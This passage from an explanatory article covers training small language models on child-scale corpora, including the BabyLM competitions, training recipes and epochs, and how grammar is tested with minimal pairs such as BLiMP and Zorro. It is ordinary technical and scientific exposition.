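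The synthetic children also make few grammatical mistakes from the age of five, though real children go on making them. Each synthetic turn follows too neatly from the one before. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) reports the same exaggerated alignment when Llama 3 and GPT-4o play parent and child. The models came close on individual words and utterances but did not reproduce how parents and children converse.

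Bunzeck and Padovani question whether text written by language models belongs in these studies, and Jumelet and colleagues left it out of BabyBabelLM. Its flaws may come from the prompting, however. In a pilot study, Bunzeck and Padovani fine-tuned a small model on CHILDES transcripts and had it write 250 new dialogues. Of the utterances, 39 per cent were fragments and 9 per cent had two or more predicates, close to the figures for real talk with young children. The researchers have not yet established whether the dialogues make sense or suit the child's age.

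### What a transcript leaves out

Real transcripts also leave out much of what a child experiences. Stress, pitch and pauses help listeners group words, but a plain text file keeps almost none of them. Researchers often can't go back to the recordings, since only 42 per cent of the CHILDES collections have audio and 12 per cent have video. TalkBank's *CHILDES-Aligned Derived Corpus* (2026) matches 413 hours of English recordings to their transcripts, but the clips contain only the children's own speech. Projects such as SAYCam, BabyView and the First 1,000 Days recordings keep sound and video together, but for small numbers of children.

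English text also puts spaces between words, unlike speech. Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so even the word budget is hard to apply. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), entrants who compile their own corpus have to stay under 102 million words, as counted by a program that estimates word boundaries.

The spoken lines also leave out the setting. Ross could see the breakfast that his father called a beautiful mess. A reader of the transcript learns about it from a note at the top of the file, but a model that gets only the spoken lines has nothing to connect the words to. Bazin and colleagues add that caregivers point and look at the same things as the child, and they doubt that a word heard on television counts for as much as one from a parent who is doing this.

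CHILDES combines transcripts from thousands of children, so the training text switches from one family to another every few thousand words. It covers far more speakers, homes and topics than any child encounters, with little of the repetition that comes from one household's meals, baths and bedtimes. The sample is also not representative of families worldwide. English has more collections and more children in the archive than any other language, and most of the bilingual collections pair English with another language. The English transcripts come from homes where adults often talk to small children and agreed to let a researcher record them.

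The subtitles and Simple Wikipedia text used as filler distort the corpus. People in films hesitate, interrupt themselves and start again less often than people at home. Bazin and colleagues note that many subtitles are translations of a script, so it is debatable whether they count as transcribed speech. Without subtitles, transcribed speech falls from 59 per cent of the BabyLM corpus to 37 per cent. Simple Wikipedia has short sentences and common words, but it is still encyclopedia prose, not conversation.

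### What "developmentally plausible" means

Researchers call such corpora developmentally plausible. Jumelet and colleagues use the term for text that approximates the language children encounter, but Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on what that requires. In the studies they reviewed, transcribed speech made up anywhere from none to all of the training text. Nobody has settled how much of a corpus should be written text or how much of the speech should be addressed to a child, and Bazin and colleagues don't propose proportions of their own.

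Part of the disagreement is about what age of learner a corpus should represent. Written text makes up 41 per cent of the BabyLM corpus, which might suit a twelve-year-old who reads a lot. A five-year-old encounters written language mostly by being read to, which supplies only a small share of the words they hear. Since children use the hierarchical rule for questions by about four and a half, a corpus for studying how they learn it should resemble a five-year-old's input. Jumelet and colleagues describe BabyBabelLM as modelling the language a person encounters until they have acquired their native language, but it includes exam papers for 18-year-olds.

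Age-appropriate content does not make a corpus child-sized either. At the Denver rate, a child would need about 19,000 years to hear the 88 billion tokens of web text that Li and colleagues filtered to the primary-school curriculum.

Even for a single age, the right mixture depends on the child. A corpus of only child-directed speech would be unrealistic for a toddler in Chicago, who also overhears a good deal of talk, and much more so for a Tsimane baby in Bolivia, who hears almost only talk addressed to other people.

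## Training a model from scratch on a child-sized corpus

Two laboratories can train on the same 10 million words and end up with very different models, because each also has to choose how to split the text into tokens, how large a network to use, whether the network predicts the next word or a masked one, and how many times it goes through the text. The number of passes matters most for the comparison with children, because most of these models go through their corpus several times.

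### One run, step by step

The researcher first needs a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into tokens. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which builds its list of units from the corpus. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit, until the list reaches the size the researcher has set. In English text, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and "th" and "e" become "the". Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. According to *URCHIN* (2026), which describes an entry to the latest BabyLM competition, the organisers' tokenisers have 16,384 units. Feng and Frank, who train on corpora as small as 25,000 words, used 7,500 units in some experiments and 16,000 in others.

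A ready-made tokeniser would bring in information from outside the small corpus. GPT-2's, for example, reflects which letter sequences are common on the web. The 2026 BabyLM rules, which Choshen and colleagues set out, forbid entrants to give their model the weights or tokeniser of a larger helper model. The rules set limits in words, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that token counts cannot replace them. In the organisers' own runs, 100 million words came to about 160 million tokens.

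The network is almost always a transformer, which passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text, and learned weights determine how much each position contributes to the others. The models in this field have about 14 million to 140 million weights, far fewer than commercial models.

Before training, when its weights were random, Feng and Frank's larger network preferred the grammatical sentence in 48.4 per cent of minimal pairs, where guessing gives 50 per cent. After training on 25,000 words of family conversation, it reached 59.4 per cent. A network that starts with random weights still has inductive biases. Its architecture and training procedure make it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

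Training minimises the average loss over the corpus. For a text of *N* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*_N, a model that predicts the next token has the loss

L(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σₜ log₂ *p*_θ(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for all the network's weights, and *p*_θ is the probability the network gives to the token at position *t*, given the tokens before it. If a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, and the average is 2 bits.

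The training program works through the text in batches. After each batch it adjusts all the weights at once by the rule θ ← θ − η∇L, where the gradient ∇L is the slope of the loss for each weight and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe a plain GPT-2 run. They cut the corpus into passages of 512 tokens and put 16 passages in a batch. The learning rate rises to 0.00005 over the first 1 per cent of the run and then gradually falls. Each pass through the corpus, or epoch, covers 160 million tokens, so the weights change about 20,000 times per epoch and about 200,000 times over ten epochs.

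During training, the researcher saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at set points. Since 2025, BabyLM has required a checkpoint every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. Researchers can use these checkpoints to compare the order in which abilities appear in models and in children. In the 2025 entries, scores on grammatical minimal pairs rose with more training, but scores on forming the past tense of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words.

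Researchers also repeat the run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights, because chance affects the result. For most corpus sizes, Feng and Frank trained nine models, using three seeds on each of three text samples. Competition entrants often lack the resources to do this. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares two models trained on 10 million words, each with a single seed. The one with an extra training objective scored 1.9 points higher on a grammar test, but it also had more weights (136 million against 123 million). The gain could come from the objective, the extra weights or chance.

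### Predicting the next word or a hidden one

The formula above describes causal training, the left-to-right method behind GPT models. In masked training, the method behind BERT, the program hides a random set of tokens, *M*, and the network predicts them from everything that remains:

L(θ) = −(1/|*M*|) Σ_{t∈M} log₂ *p*_θ(*w*ₜ | the passage with *M* hidden)

In the sentence "The girl who is waiting can swim", a causal model has to predict "can" from "The girl who is waiting" alone. A masked model also has "swim", which makes an auxiliary verb much more likely.

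Causal training has an advantage because the network learns from predicting every token in the corpus on every pass. Masked training usually hides 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens, so a network needs several passes to predict most of them at least once. Each pass hides a different set, so a second pass is less repetitive for a masked model than for a causal one.

Masked models have done better than causal models on tests of grammar. Bazin and colleagues compared published scores on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. The best purely causal model, a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, scored the grammatical sentence higher in 75 per cent of pairs, while a masked model trained on a tenth as much text did so in 80 per cent. But masked training is less like listening, because a listener hears words in order and must start processing a sentence before hearing the rest of it.

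### Why large networks overfit small corpora

A network with far more weights than training words can lower its loss by memorising the text. If a corpus contains "Mark is making a mess" once, then after enough passes the network can put nearly all its probability on "mess" after "Mark is making a". That prediction is accurate on the training text but poor on new text in which Mark is making a cake. Researchers call this overfitting. The training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out text levels off and then rises.

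The 123-million-weight model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* had about twelve weights for every word of its corpus. Feng and Frank's larger network had 91.6 million weights, or more than 900 per word when they trained it on 100,000 words. By contrast, LLaMA-3.2-3b has about 3 billion weights and 9 trillion tokens of training text, or some 3,000 tokens per weight.

Researchers can reduce overfitting by using a smaller network, or by keeping the checkpoint that predicts held-out text best instead of the last one. They can also regularise the network, which makes it harder for it to memorise the training text. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping the network predict the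 training text.

Researchers usually choose the amount of regularisation by habit. Feng and Frank compared their standard recipe of 10 per cent dropout, a weight decay of 0.1 and 20 epochs with seven alternatives. They used two kinds of text (recordings from children's homes and synthetic dialogue), two network sizes and five corpus sizes from 100,000 to 1.6 million words. This gave 20 cases and 480 training runs, with 120 more to check the best recipes. The standard recipe was not the best in any case. In 14 of the 20, the best recipe had the strongest regularisation and the longest training, with 30 per cent dropout, a weight decay of 0.5 and 40 epochs.

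The choice of training recipe changed one of their conclusions. With the standard recipe, the larger network needed between 800,000 and 1.6 million words of home recordings before it predicted held-out speech better than a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences. With the tuned recipe, it overtook the count model between 400,000 and 800,000 words. On the synthetic dialogue, tuning did not change the range in which the larger network overtook the count model.

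Using a fixed training recipe therefore underestimates what a network can learn from a small corpus, and may do so more for some corpora than for others. The best recipe was at the edge of the range Feng and Frank tried, so even stronger regularisation might do better. They chose recipes by how well the models predicted held-out text, and a model that predicts text better has not necessarily learned more grammar.

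### Ten passes through the corpus

Training for forty epochs may suit a network, but no child hears the same 1.6 million words forty times. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion words in total. At the average rate in the Denver recordings, a child would need 216 years to hear that many. Ten passes through the 10-million-word corpus would take 22 years at the same rate, although the corpus contains only about as many words as a two-year-old has heard.

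Children hear many sentences repeatedly, for example at mealtimes or from a favourite picture book. A realistic corpus already contains these repetitions, and training for extra epochs multiplies them.

The first two BabyLM competitions put no limit on the number of epochs. The organisers argued in 2024 that people remember the language they have heard and "can continue to access and learn from these memories". Bazin and colleagues object that this idea makes strong assumptions about how people acquire syntax and that the organisers did not justify it. They add that a model trained for ten epochs has more data, and more structured data, than an infant who hears each utterance once.

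A single epoch is not obviously the fair equivalent of a child hearing the corpus once, because a network changes its weights by a tiny amount at each step and a child may well learn more from one hearing than a network does from one pass. But each further epoch repeats every word in its original order, whereas people soon forget the exact wording of most of what they hear and remember the gist. Rehearsing the gist might help with learning meaning but do little for learning the order of words in a question. The organisers have not estimated how often a child goes back over a sentence, so the number of epochs is still a modelling choice that isn't based on measurement.

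In 2025 the organisers limited training to 100 million words in the 10-million-word track and a billion in the others, counting repeats, which comes to ten epochs on the standard corpora. Charpentier and colleagues explained that dozens or hundreds of exposures to the same input are implausible for a child, and that models in 2024 had done better with more epochs, which favoured teams with more computing power. Workshop papers outside the competition are exempt. The organisers chose not to limit computation itself, partly because they doubt that the entries use more of it than a child's brain does.

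Checkpoints partly solve the problem. In a run on the full 100-million-word corpus, the checkpoint at 100 million words has been trained on the text once. It probably performs worse than a model from a run planned as a single epoch, because the learning rate is still high at that point.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM competition's two main tracks, Strict (100 million words) and Strict-Small (10 million words), have run every year. The competition accepts any architecture that can assign probabilities, or approximations of them, to strings of text. The organisers hold some tests back until shortly before the deadline to stop entrants from tuning their models to the tests.

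ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both tracks in 2023. In an ordinary transformer, the input to each layer is the sum of the previous layer's input and output, so the outputs of all earlier layers count equally. In ELC-BERT, short for "Every Layer Counts", the network learns during training how much weight each layer gives to the output of each earlier one, so a layer can draw heavily on the second layer, say, and almost ignore the fifth. Trained on 10 million words, ELC-BERT scored 80 per cent on BLiMP. MiniBERTa, a more conventional masked model trained on the same number of words from Wikipedia and self-published books, scored 73. The weighted connections may not be the reason ELC-BERT won, however, since Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that they had proved unnecessary. The win may instead be due to the rest of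 the design, which came from LTG-BERT, a masked model designed for small amounts of data.

Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which trains one network on both the causal and the masked task, in proportions the researcher chooses. To predict the fifth token, a causal model normally uses its output at position four, while a masked model hides that token and uses its output at position five. GPT-BERT shifts the masked prediction back by one, so that both tasks use the output at position four. The same network can then switch between the tasks, with later tokens visible only for the masked one. GPT-BERT scored 81 per cent on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86 per cent with 100 million, the highest scores in Bazin and colleagues' comparison.

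The 2024 competition also found a strong relationship between the amount of computation and the score, which was one reason for limiting repeated passes through the training data. In 2025, with the limit in place, this relationship appeared only in a new track in which models learned from a teacher.

The 2025 organisers gave separate awards for human-likeness and for language tasks, which cover grammar, world knowledge and understanding of text. The human-likeness score measures how well a model's predictions match people's reading times, the forms people choose for invented words, and the ages at which children learn words. The table shows the winners beside some of the organisers' baselines, the models entrants try to beat. The GPT-BERT in the table did most of its training on the masked task. BitMar was the only entry in the image track.

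| Track | Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | GPT-BERT (baseline) | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| 100 million words | GPT-2 (baseline) | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| 100 million words | CLASS-IT | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| 10 million words | GPT-BERT (baseline) | 57.3 | 9.5 |
| 10 million words | GPT-2 (baseline) | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 8.4 |
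| 10 million words | MoEP | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Teacher | SimPO (baseline) | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Teacher | BLM | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Images | Flamingo (baseline) | 55.8 | 4.1 |
| Images | BitMar | 49.0 | −9.3 |

No entry trained on 100 million words matched the previous year's winner on language tasks, but at 10 million words AMLM-Hard-Decay beat it by one point. The models that did best on language tasks were often poor at predicting human behaviour. MoEP won on human-likeness at 10 million words, though much of its lead came from the test of when children learn words.

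The two GPT-2 baselines share an architecture and a training recipe, so comparing them shows the effect of more text. Training on ten times as many words raised the language score from 49.1 to 55.4. GPT-BERT gained about as much, but the version trained on the larger corpus also had about four times as many weights.

The 2026 competition, the first with a multilingual track, kept the limit on repeated passes. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports that one of its Strict models beat the official GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests, and that another beat it on seven. GPT-2 is a modest standard, given how far it trailed GPT-BERT in 2025. The paper also found that the baseline tended to learn words in roughly the reverse of children's order (a significant negative correlation), while the model that beat it on seven tests showed no reliable correlation.

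Song and colleagues organised a separate contest for Chinese, which drew 18 teams in 2026. GPT-2-style models placed fifth and seventh and BERT-style models eighth and ninth, with less than two points between fifth and ninth place. The advantage of masked training was much less visible than on BLiMP, although a masked model won the language-understanding part of the contest.

### Curricula, teachers and images

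Children hear longer and more complex sentences as they grow, so many researchers have tried training models on a curriculum, with text ordered from easy to hard. This was the most common approach in the 2025 competition and a popular one in the previous two. Entrants have sorted text by sentence length, word variety, and how deeply phrases are nested, but Bazin and colleagues report that none of these orderings consistently improved scores. Text that looks easy to a linguist is not necessarily easy for a network, and a network that starts from random weights might need varied examples early on.

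Choosing training material based on the model's own performance has worked better. AMLM-Hard-Decay adjusts which tokens it hides during training according to how hard they are for the model to predict. Simple Diffusion, the 2025 winner on language tasks at 100 million words, also hides easy tokens less often. Other researchers order the text by how strongly each part influences the model's predictions. Such methods use information about the learner's current errors that parents don't have in this form, and Bazin and colleagues note that they may not be psychologically plausible.

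In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the full set of probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the possible next words, which gives it more information than the one word that actually came next. Baby Llama, an entry to the 2023 competition, was distilled from two larger models trained only on the 10-million-word corpus, and it outperformed both. The extra information came from the same 10 million words, so Baby Llama stayed within the word limit. Distilling from a teacher trained on trillions of words would exceed the limit, and the 2026 rules count a teacher's training words towards the student's limit if the student learns from its probabilities.

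The 2025 teacher track let entrants use a large teacher model's text or scores but not its probabilities. In the organisers' baseline, a GPT-2 student receives the first 256 tokens of a passage and writes a continuation. Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, then corrects the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student trains on the corrected passage and then learns to prefer the teacher's version to its own. In the winning entry, BLM, the student completes a story, and the teacher scores it for readability, coherence and creativity.

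BLM beat the baseline by only 0.3 points on language tasks, and both scored slightly below the plain GPT-2 trained on 100 million words. Salhan and colleagues did find that training with a teacher made a small model's conversational replies more grammatical and cohesive. Parents also correct and respond to children, but a parent learned the language from a human amount of input. A large model that rewrites the student's sentences can supply examples of constructions that the original corpus lacked, which makes the result harder to use as evidence about what that corpus can teach.

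Adding images to the training data has helped little so far. The organisers supplied a corpus of 100 million words, half from ordinary text and half from captions, with 2.9 million images. In 2024 no entry beat the organisers' baselines. In 2025 the only entry, BitMar, scored 26.7 on tests that involve images, against 49.3 and 49.7 for the two baselines. On language tasks, the better baseline scored 55.8, almost the same as the GPT-2 trained on text alone. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) confirmed that models trained on images and text did worse on purely linguistic tests than models trained on text, and tried to recover the loss by averaging the weights of the two kinds of model.

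The track's design may partly explain the weak results. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made image representations they gave entrants may have limited performance. Captions also describe a photograph to a stranger, whereas a father might talk about a mess on the table in front of him, and they replace half of the model's ordinary training text. Choshen and colleagues closed both the image and the teacher track in 2026, citing a lack of entries and weak results. Entrants may still use images or a teacher in the two main tracks, but the words in the captions and the teacher's replies count towards the limit.

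## Testing what a small model has learned

A model's loss on held-out text depends on how well it predicts names, topics and stock phrases, as well as on its grammar. Researchers use minimal pairs to measure grammar separately. They can't just ask a small model whether a sentence is grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out that a model whose training data didn't include the word "grammatical" could not answer, however much it had learned about sentence structure.

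### Scoring a minimal pair

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) includes the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". For a left-to-right model, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. These products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the word probabilities instead (here to base 2). The table shows this calculation with made-up probabilities.

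| Word | "The cats annoy Tim" | "The cats annoys Tim" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8, log −3 | 1/8, log −3 |
| cats | 1/512, log −9 | 1/512, log −9 |
| annoy / annoys | 1/2048, log −11 | 1/16384, log −14 |
| Tim | 1/256, log −8 | 1/128, log −7 |
| Sum | −31 | −33 |

The grammatical sentence has the higher sum, so the model passes. The two-point difference means that the model assigns this sentence four times the probability of the other, but a much smaller difference would count the same.

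The total probability that a model gives to "The cats annoy Tim" or "The cats annoys Tim" includes the probability of "Tim", although the error is in the verb. Some researchers therefore compare only the probabilities of "annoy" and "annoys" after "The cats". Warstadt and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar averages over many kinds of sentence pair, though one of their models did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences.

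Sentence length can reverse the result, because every extra word lowers the total log probability. Suppose the grammatical sentence were "The cats who live next door annoy Tim", and the four added words contributed −18. Its total would be −49, lower than the ungrammatical sentence's −33. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this, giving about −6.1 (−49/8) for the grammatical sentence and −8.3 (−33/4) for the ungrammatical one.

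Normalising per token can also create an error. If the tokeniser splits "annoys" into "annoy" and "s", with log probabilities of −11 and −3, the ungrammatical "The cats annoys Tim" still sums to −33 but now has five tokens. Its average is −6.6, which is higher than the −7.75 for "The cats annoy Tim", so the model fails a pair that it passed on the sum.

Published scores use both methods. Warstadt and colleagues compare sums, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which tests many models on a common set of tasks, compares averages per token. The choice can matter when an effect is small. Feng and Frank tested whether a model learned more grammar from 250,000 words when they came from more children's homes. The improvement was statistically significant with per-token scores (*p* = 0.044) but not with sums (*p* = 0.085).

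A rare word can reverse the result even when the sentences are equally long. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". Suppose a model gives "Cordelia" a base-2 log-probability of −20 and "He" −5, and gives "herself" −9 in the first sentence and −15 in the second. If the four words in between contribute −13 in both sentences, the totals are −42 and −33. The model gives "herself" 64 times as much probability in the grammatical sentence, but it still fails because the ungrammatical sentence has the higher total. Dividing by length doesn't help, so the two sentences have to use the same words.

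To score a sentence with a masked model, researchers either show it the whole sentence and sum the losses at every position, or hide each word in turn and sum the losses on the hidden words. Neither sum is a true sentence probability, because the model predicts each word from the words after it as well as those before it.

Huebner and colleagues found that the choice between scoring whole sentences and hiding each word in turn could change a model's score by more than ten points. Standard masked training leaves some of the words to be predicted visible, so the network can learn to copy its input, including errors. RoBERTa, a large masked model trained on 30 billion words, scored 82.5 per cent on whole sentences and 90.2 per cent with words hidden in turn. BabyBERTa, whose training left no such words visible, scored 78 per cent with both methods. It was therefore about 5 points behind RoBERTa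 on whole sentences and 12 points behind with words hidden in turn.

### BLiMP and Zorro

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. Warstadt and colleagues wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a list of more than 3,000 words. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item.

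The table gives examples with scores for a 5-gram model built from 3.1 billion tokens of news, a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights, and individual people.

| Area | Example pair | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
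| Words like "ever" | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Limits on forming questions | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 areas | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Untrained networks can score above or below 50 per cent. Feng and Frank's scored between 46.1 and 54.8 per cent on Zorro, a similar test, depending on their size and tokeniser. A score slightly above 50 per cent therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the same network's score before training.

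An average score can also hide opposite changes. After training on 25,000 words of family conversation, one of Feng and Frank's networks had gained 33.5 points on choosing between forms such as "he" and "him" and 0.1 on subject-verb agreement, but had lost 13.7 on the rules for leaving words out (ellipsis).

A model trained on speech to toddlers may fail a grammar test only because its training data lacked some of the words in the test. To choose between "disgust" and "disgusts" when the subject is "casseroles", for example, it has to recognise "casseroles" as a plural noun. Warstadt and colleagues found this problem in a model that treated each word as one token. It scored 5.2 points lower on agreement with irregular nouns, because more of them, such as "theses" and "alumni", were missing from its vocabulary.

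Huebner and colleagues built the Zorro test entirely from words in BabyBERTa's own vocabulary. It has 46,000 sentence pairs in 23 sets. They also balanced the word lists so that the words in each were about equally frequent in speech to children, simplified news and Wikipedia. Models trained on the three kinds of text could then take the same test without one having an advantage in vocabulary.

Zorro differs from BLiMP in grammatical coverage as well as vocabulary. It includes at least one kind of pair from 11 of BLiMP's 12 areas, but Huebner and colleagues left out kinds on which earlier models had scored poorly, which probably makes Zorro easier. The version they used in 2021 is out of date. The project's page, *Zorro*, describes a newer one with capitalised names and different word pairings, so scores from the two are not strictly comparable.

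Unknown words don't explain every low score. When Feng and Frank limited the Zorro test to words in their 25,000-word model's vocabulary, the model's score fell only from 59.4 to 59.3 per cent, so vocabulary was not the main reason for its weakness on the test.

### The human score

BLiMP's human scores come from 20 crowd workers in the United States who said they were native speakers of English. Each worker judged the same 335 pairs, five from each set, by choosing the more acceptable sentence. Individual workers agreed with BLiMP's labels 88.6 per cent of the time on average. The majority choice, which Warstadt and colleagues calculated for each pair, matched the label 96.4 per cent of the time, or on all but about 12 pairs.

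How small models compare with people depends on which human score is used. GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored 86 per cent, less than 3 points below the individual human score but about 10 below the majority score. The individual score includes slips of attention, which a majority vote mostly removes. A model has no such slips, since it gives the same sentence the same probability every time. The majority score is therefore the better guide to the grammar that speakers share, and GPT-BERT makes about four times as many errors as the majority.

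The human scores for any one area are also less precise than the model scores. BLiMP has only two sets on ellipsis, so the human figure of 85.0 per cent is based on ten pairs. GPT-2 scored 86.6 per cent on all 2,000 pairs, but this lead is too small to show that it does better than people.

The judges were all adults, while the models are meant to represent children. Bazin and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that by the age of five, children process syntax much as adults do. That may be true of grammatical rules, but a five-year-old choosing between sentences about alumni would face the same vocabulary problem as a small model.

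### Objections to minimal pairs

Linguists have long distinguished what is grammatical from what is probable. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, though nobody had much reason to say it. Hu and colleagues accept the distinction and try to show why comparing probabilities can still reveal grammar. In their account, a speaker chooses a message *m* and usually expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1), but sometimes makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence *s* is then

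P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*)

summed over all messages and both values of *g*. If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message, so log P(*s*) ≈ log P(*m*). For an ungrammatical version *s*′ with one error,

log P(*s*′) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + log *A*

where ε is the small probability of an error and *A* depends mainly on how many different errors the speaker could have made. When the two sentences express the same message, log P(*m*) cancels, and the difference between them reflects grammar alone.

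If speakers make an error in one sentence in a hundred, and ten errors are equally likely, the ungrammatical version is a thousand times less probable, a gap of about 10 bits. In the example with Cordelia, the choice of name alone made a difference of 15 bits, enough to outweigh the error. Even a one-letter change can alter the message. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon.

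Evelina Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison falls short of human ability. If probability reflected grammar, they argue, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Hu and colleagues looked for such a threshold in GPT-2 and a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They pooled sentences from five English collections and scored them in several ways, including sums and averages per token. With the best scoring method, the grammatical sentence ranked higher in at most 75 per cent of random pairings, compared with about 80 per cent when the sentences came from matched pairs.

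Hu and colleagues expected models to fail the threshold test, because sentences with different messages differ in probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. This explains how a model that knows the grammar could fail, but a model that had only partly learned it would fail too. Better evidence comes from people's ratings of sentences shown one at a time. The larger the gap between the ratings of the two sentences in a pair, the larger the gap in the models' log-probabilities tended to be, in both English and Chinese. The objection is weaker for BLiMP, because its human judges also chose between two sentences.

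The argument requires a model's probabilities to match the real frequencies of sentences reasonably well. Hu and colleagues considered this a fair assumption for the models they tested, which were trained on internet-scale text. The assumption is less safe for a model trained on 10 million words, whose estimates for rare words are poor. A small model's failure is therefore harder to interpret than a large model's.

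A model's success on a test can also mislead if a simpler model succeeds too. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) built two 5-gram models from BabyBERTa's training speech in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*. One counted sequences of words, and the other counted sequences of word classes, such as noun and verb. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and about a third of BLiMP's 67.

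Templates produce sentences with very similar structures. In four of BLiMP's six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject stands next to the verb, so counting word pairs is enough to choose the right verb form. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. A model that made the verb agree with the first noun would pass all six sets without having learned any phrase structure.

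These results cast more doubt on particular sets of test sentences than on the whole test. BabyBERTa averaged 79 per cent on Zorro, while the word-based 5-gram model averaged 63. Warstadt and colleagues also found that putting an adjective between "that" and its noun, as in "that nice man", lowered their 5-gram model's score by 35 points and the neural models' scores by only 3 to 5. Researchers therefore need to report the scores of both kinds of model for each set.

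Templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" in BLiMP and one about a flat lie on a foot in Zorro. Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. In Hu and colleagues' account, the probability of the message cancels out for the same reason. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues doubt that the effect of implausibility always cancels out, citing evidence that it affects people's judgments even when they choose between two sentences.

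They recommend examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, which have more varied structures than template-generated sentences and come with ratings from many native speakers. On those examples, the models' judgments were inconsistent with people's. Hu and colleagues reply that many such pairs are poorly matched. One pairs a sentence about falling apples with an ungrammatical one about a submarine. Results on such pairs may understate what a model knows.

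The most serious objection to using benchmarks such as BLiMP in child-scale work is that they don't measure what children know. BLiMP covers grammar that linguistics textbooks discuss, and most of it is common in any English text. Poverty of the stimulus arguments concern constructions that are rare in children's input, so researchers have built separate tests for them, such as PoSH-Bench.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues add that a single score mixes vocabulary with grammar, which develop differently in children. In recordings of six American children, pairs of children shared on average fewer than 20 per cent of their first 100 words, yet their grammars were already very similar. A model's average on BLiMP could come from learning vocabulary or grammar, and it doesn't show whether the model learned things in the same order as children.

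### Comparing the course of learning

To compare the order of learning, researchers need a record of what children know at each age. The most widely used records are the MacArthur-Bates Communative Development Inventories (CDIs), checklists on which caregivers mark the words a child understands or says. Wordbank, an open archive, collects completed forms from researchers around the world. Researchers can use these forms to calculate each word's age of acquisition, usually the age at which half of children say it.

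Models have no equivalent of a child saying a word for the first time, so researchers use a model's loss on each word as a substitute. *Baby Scale* (2026) measures the average loss on CDI words in passages of up to 180 words, and takes a lower loss as a sign that the training text supports learning that vocabulary. Tracking each word's loss across checkpoints gives the order in which the model learns the words.

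In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared how children and several neural models learned more than 600 CDI words. How often a word occurred affected the models' learning far more than the children's, while children were more influenced by whether it named something concrete. In 2023 Linnea Evanson and colleagues compared the order in which GPT-2 models and children mastered grammatical constructions. The models learned them in a consistent order, but only some of the stages matched the children's.

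Later work with child-scale data has not produced a closer match. Feng and Frank found no convincing evidence that the order in which their models learned words predicted children's order any better than word frequency did. Word frequency is an essential baseline because a model and a child might both learn "ball" before "ladder" just from encountering it more often.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compares the speed of learning instead of the order. He used repeated CDIs for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, child *i* says word *j* with probability

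P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where δ is the word's difficulty and θ the child's ability. Ability grows with age *t*:

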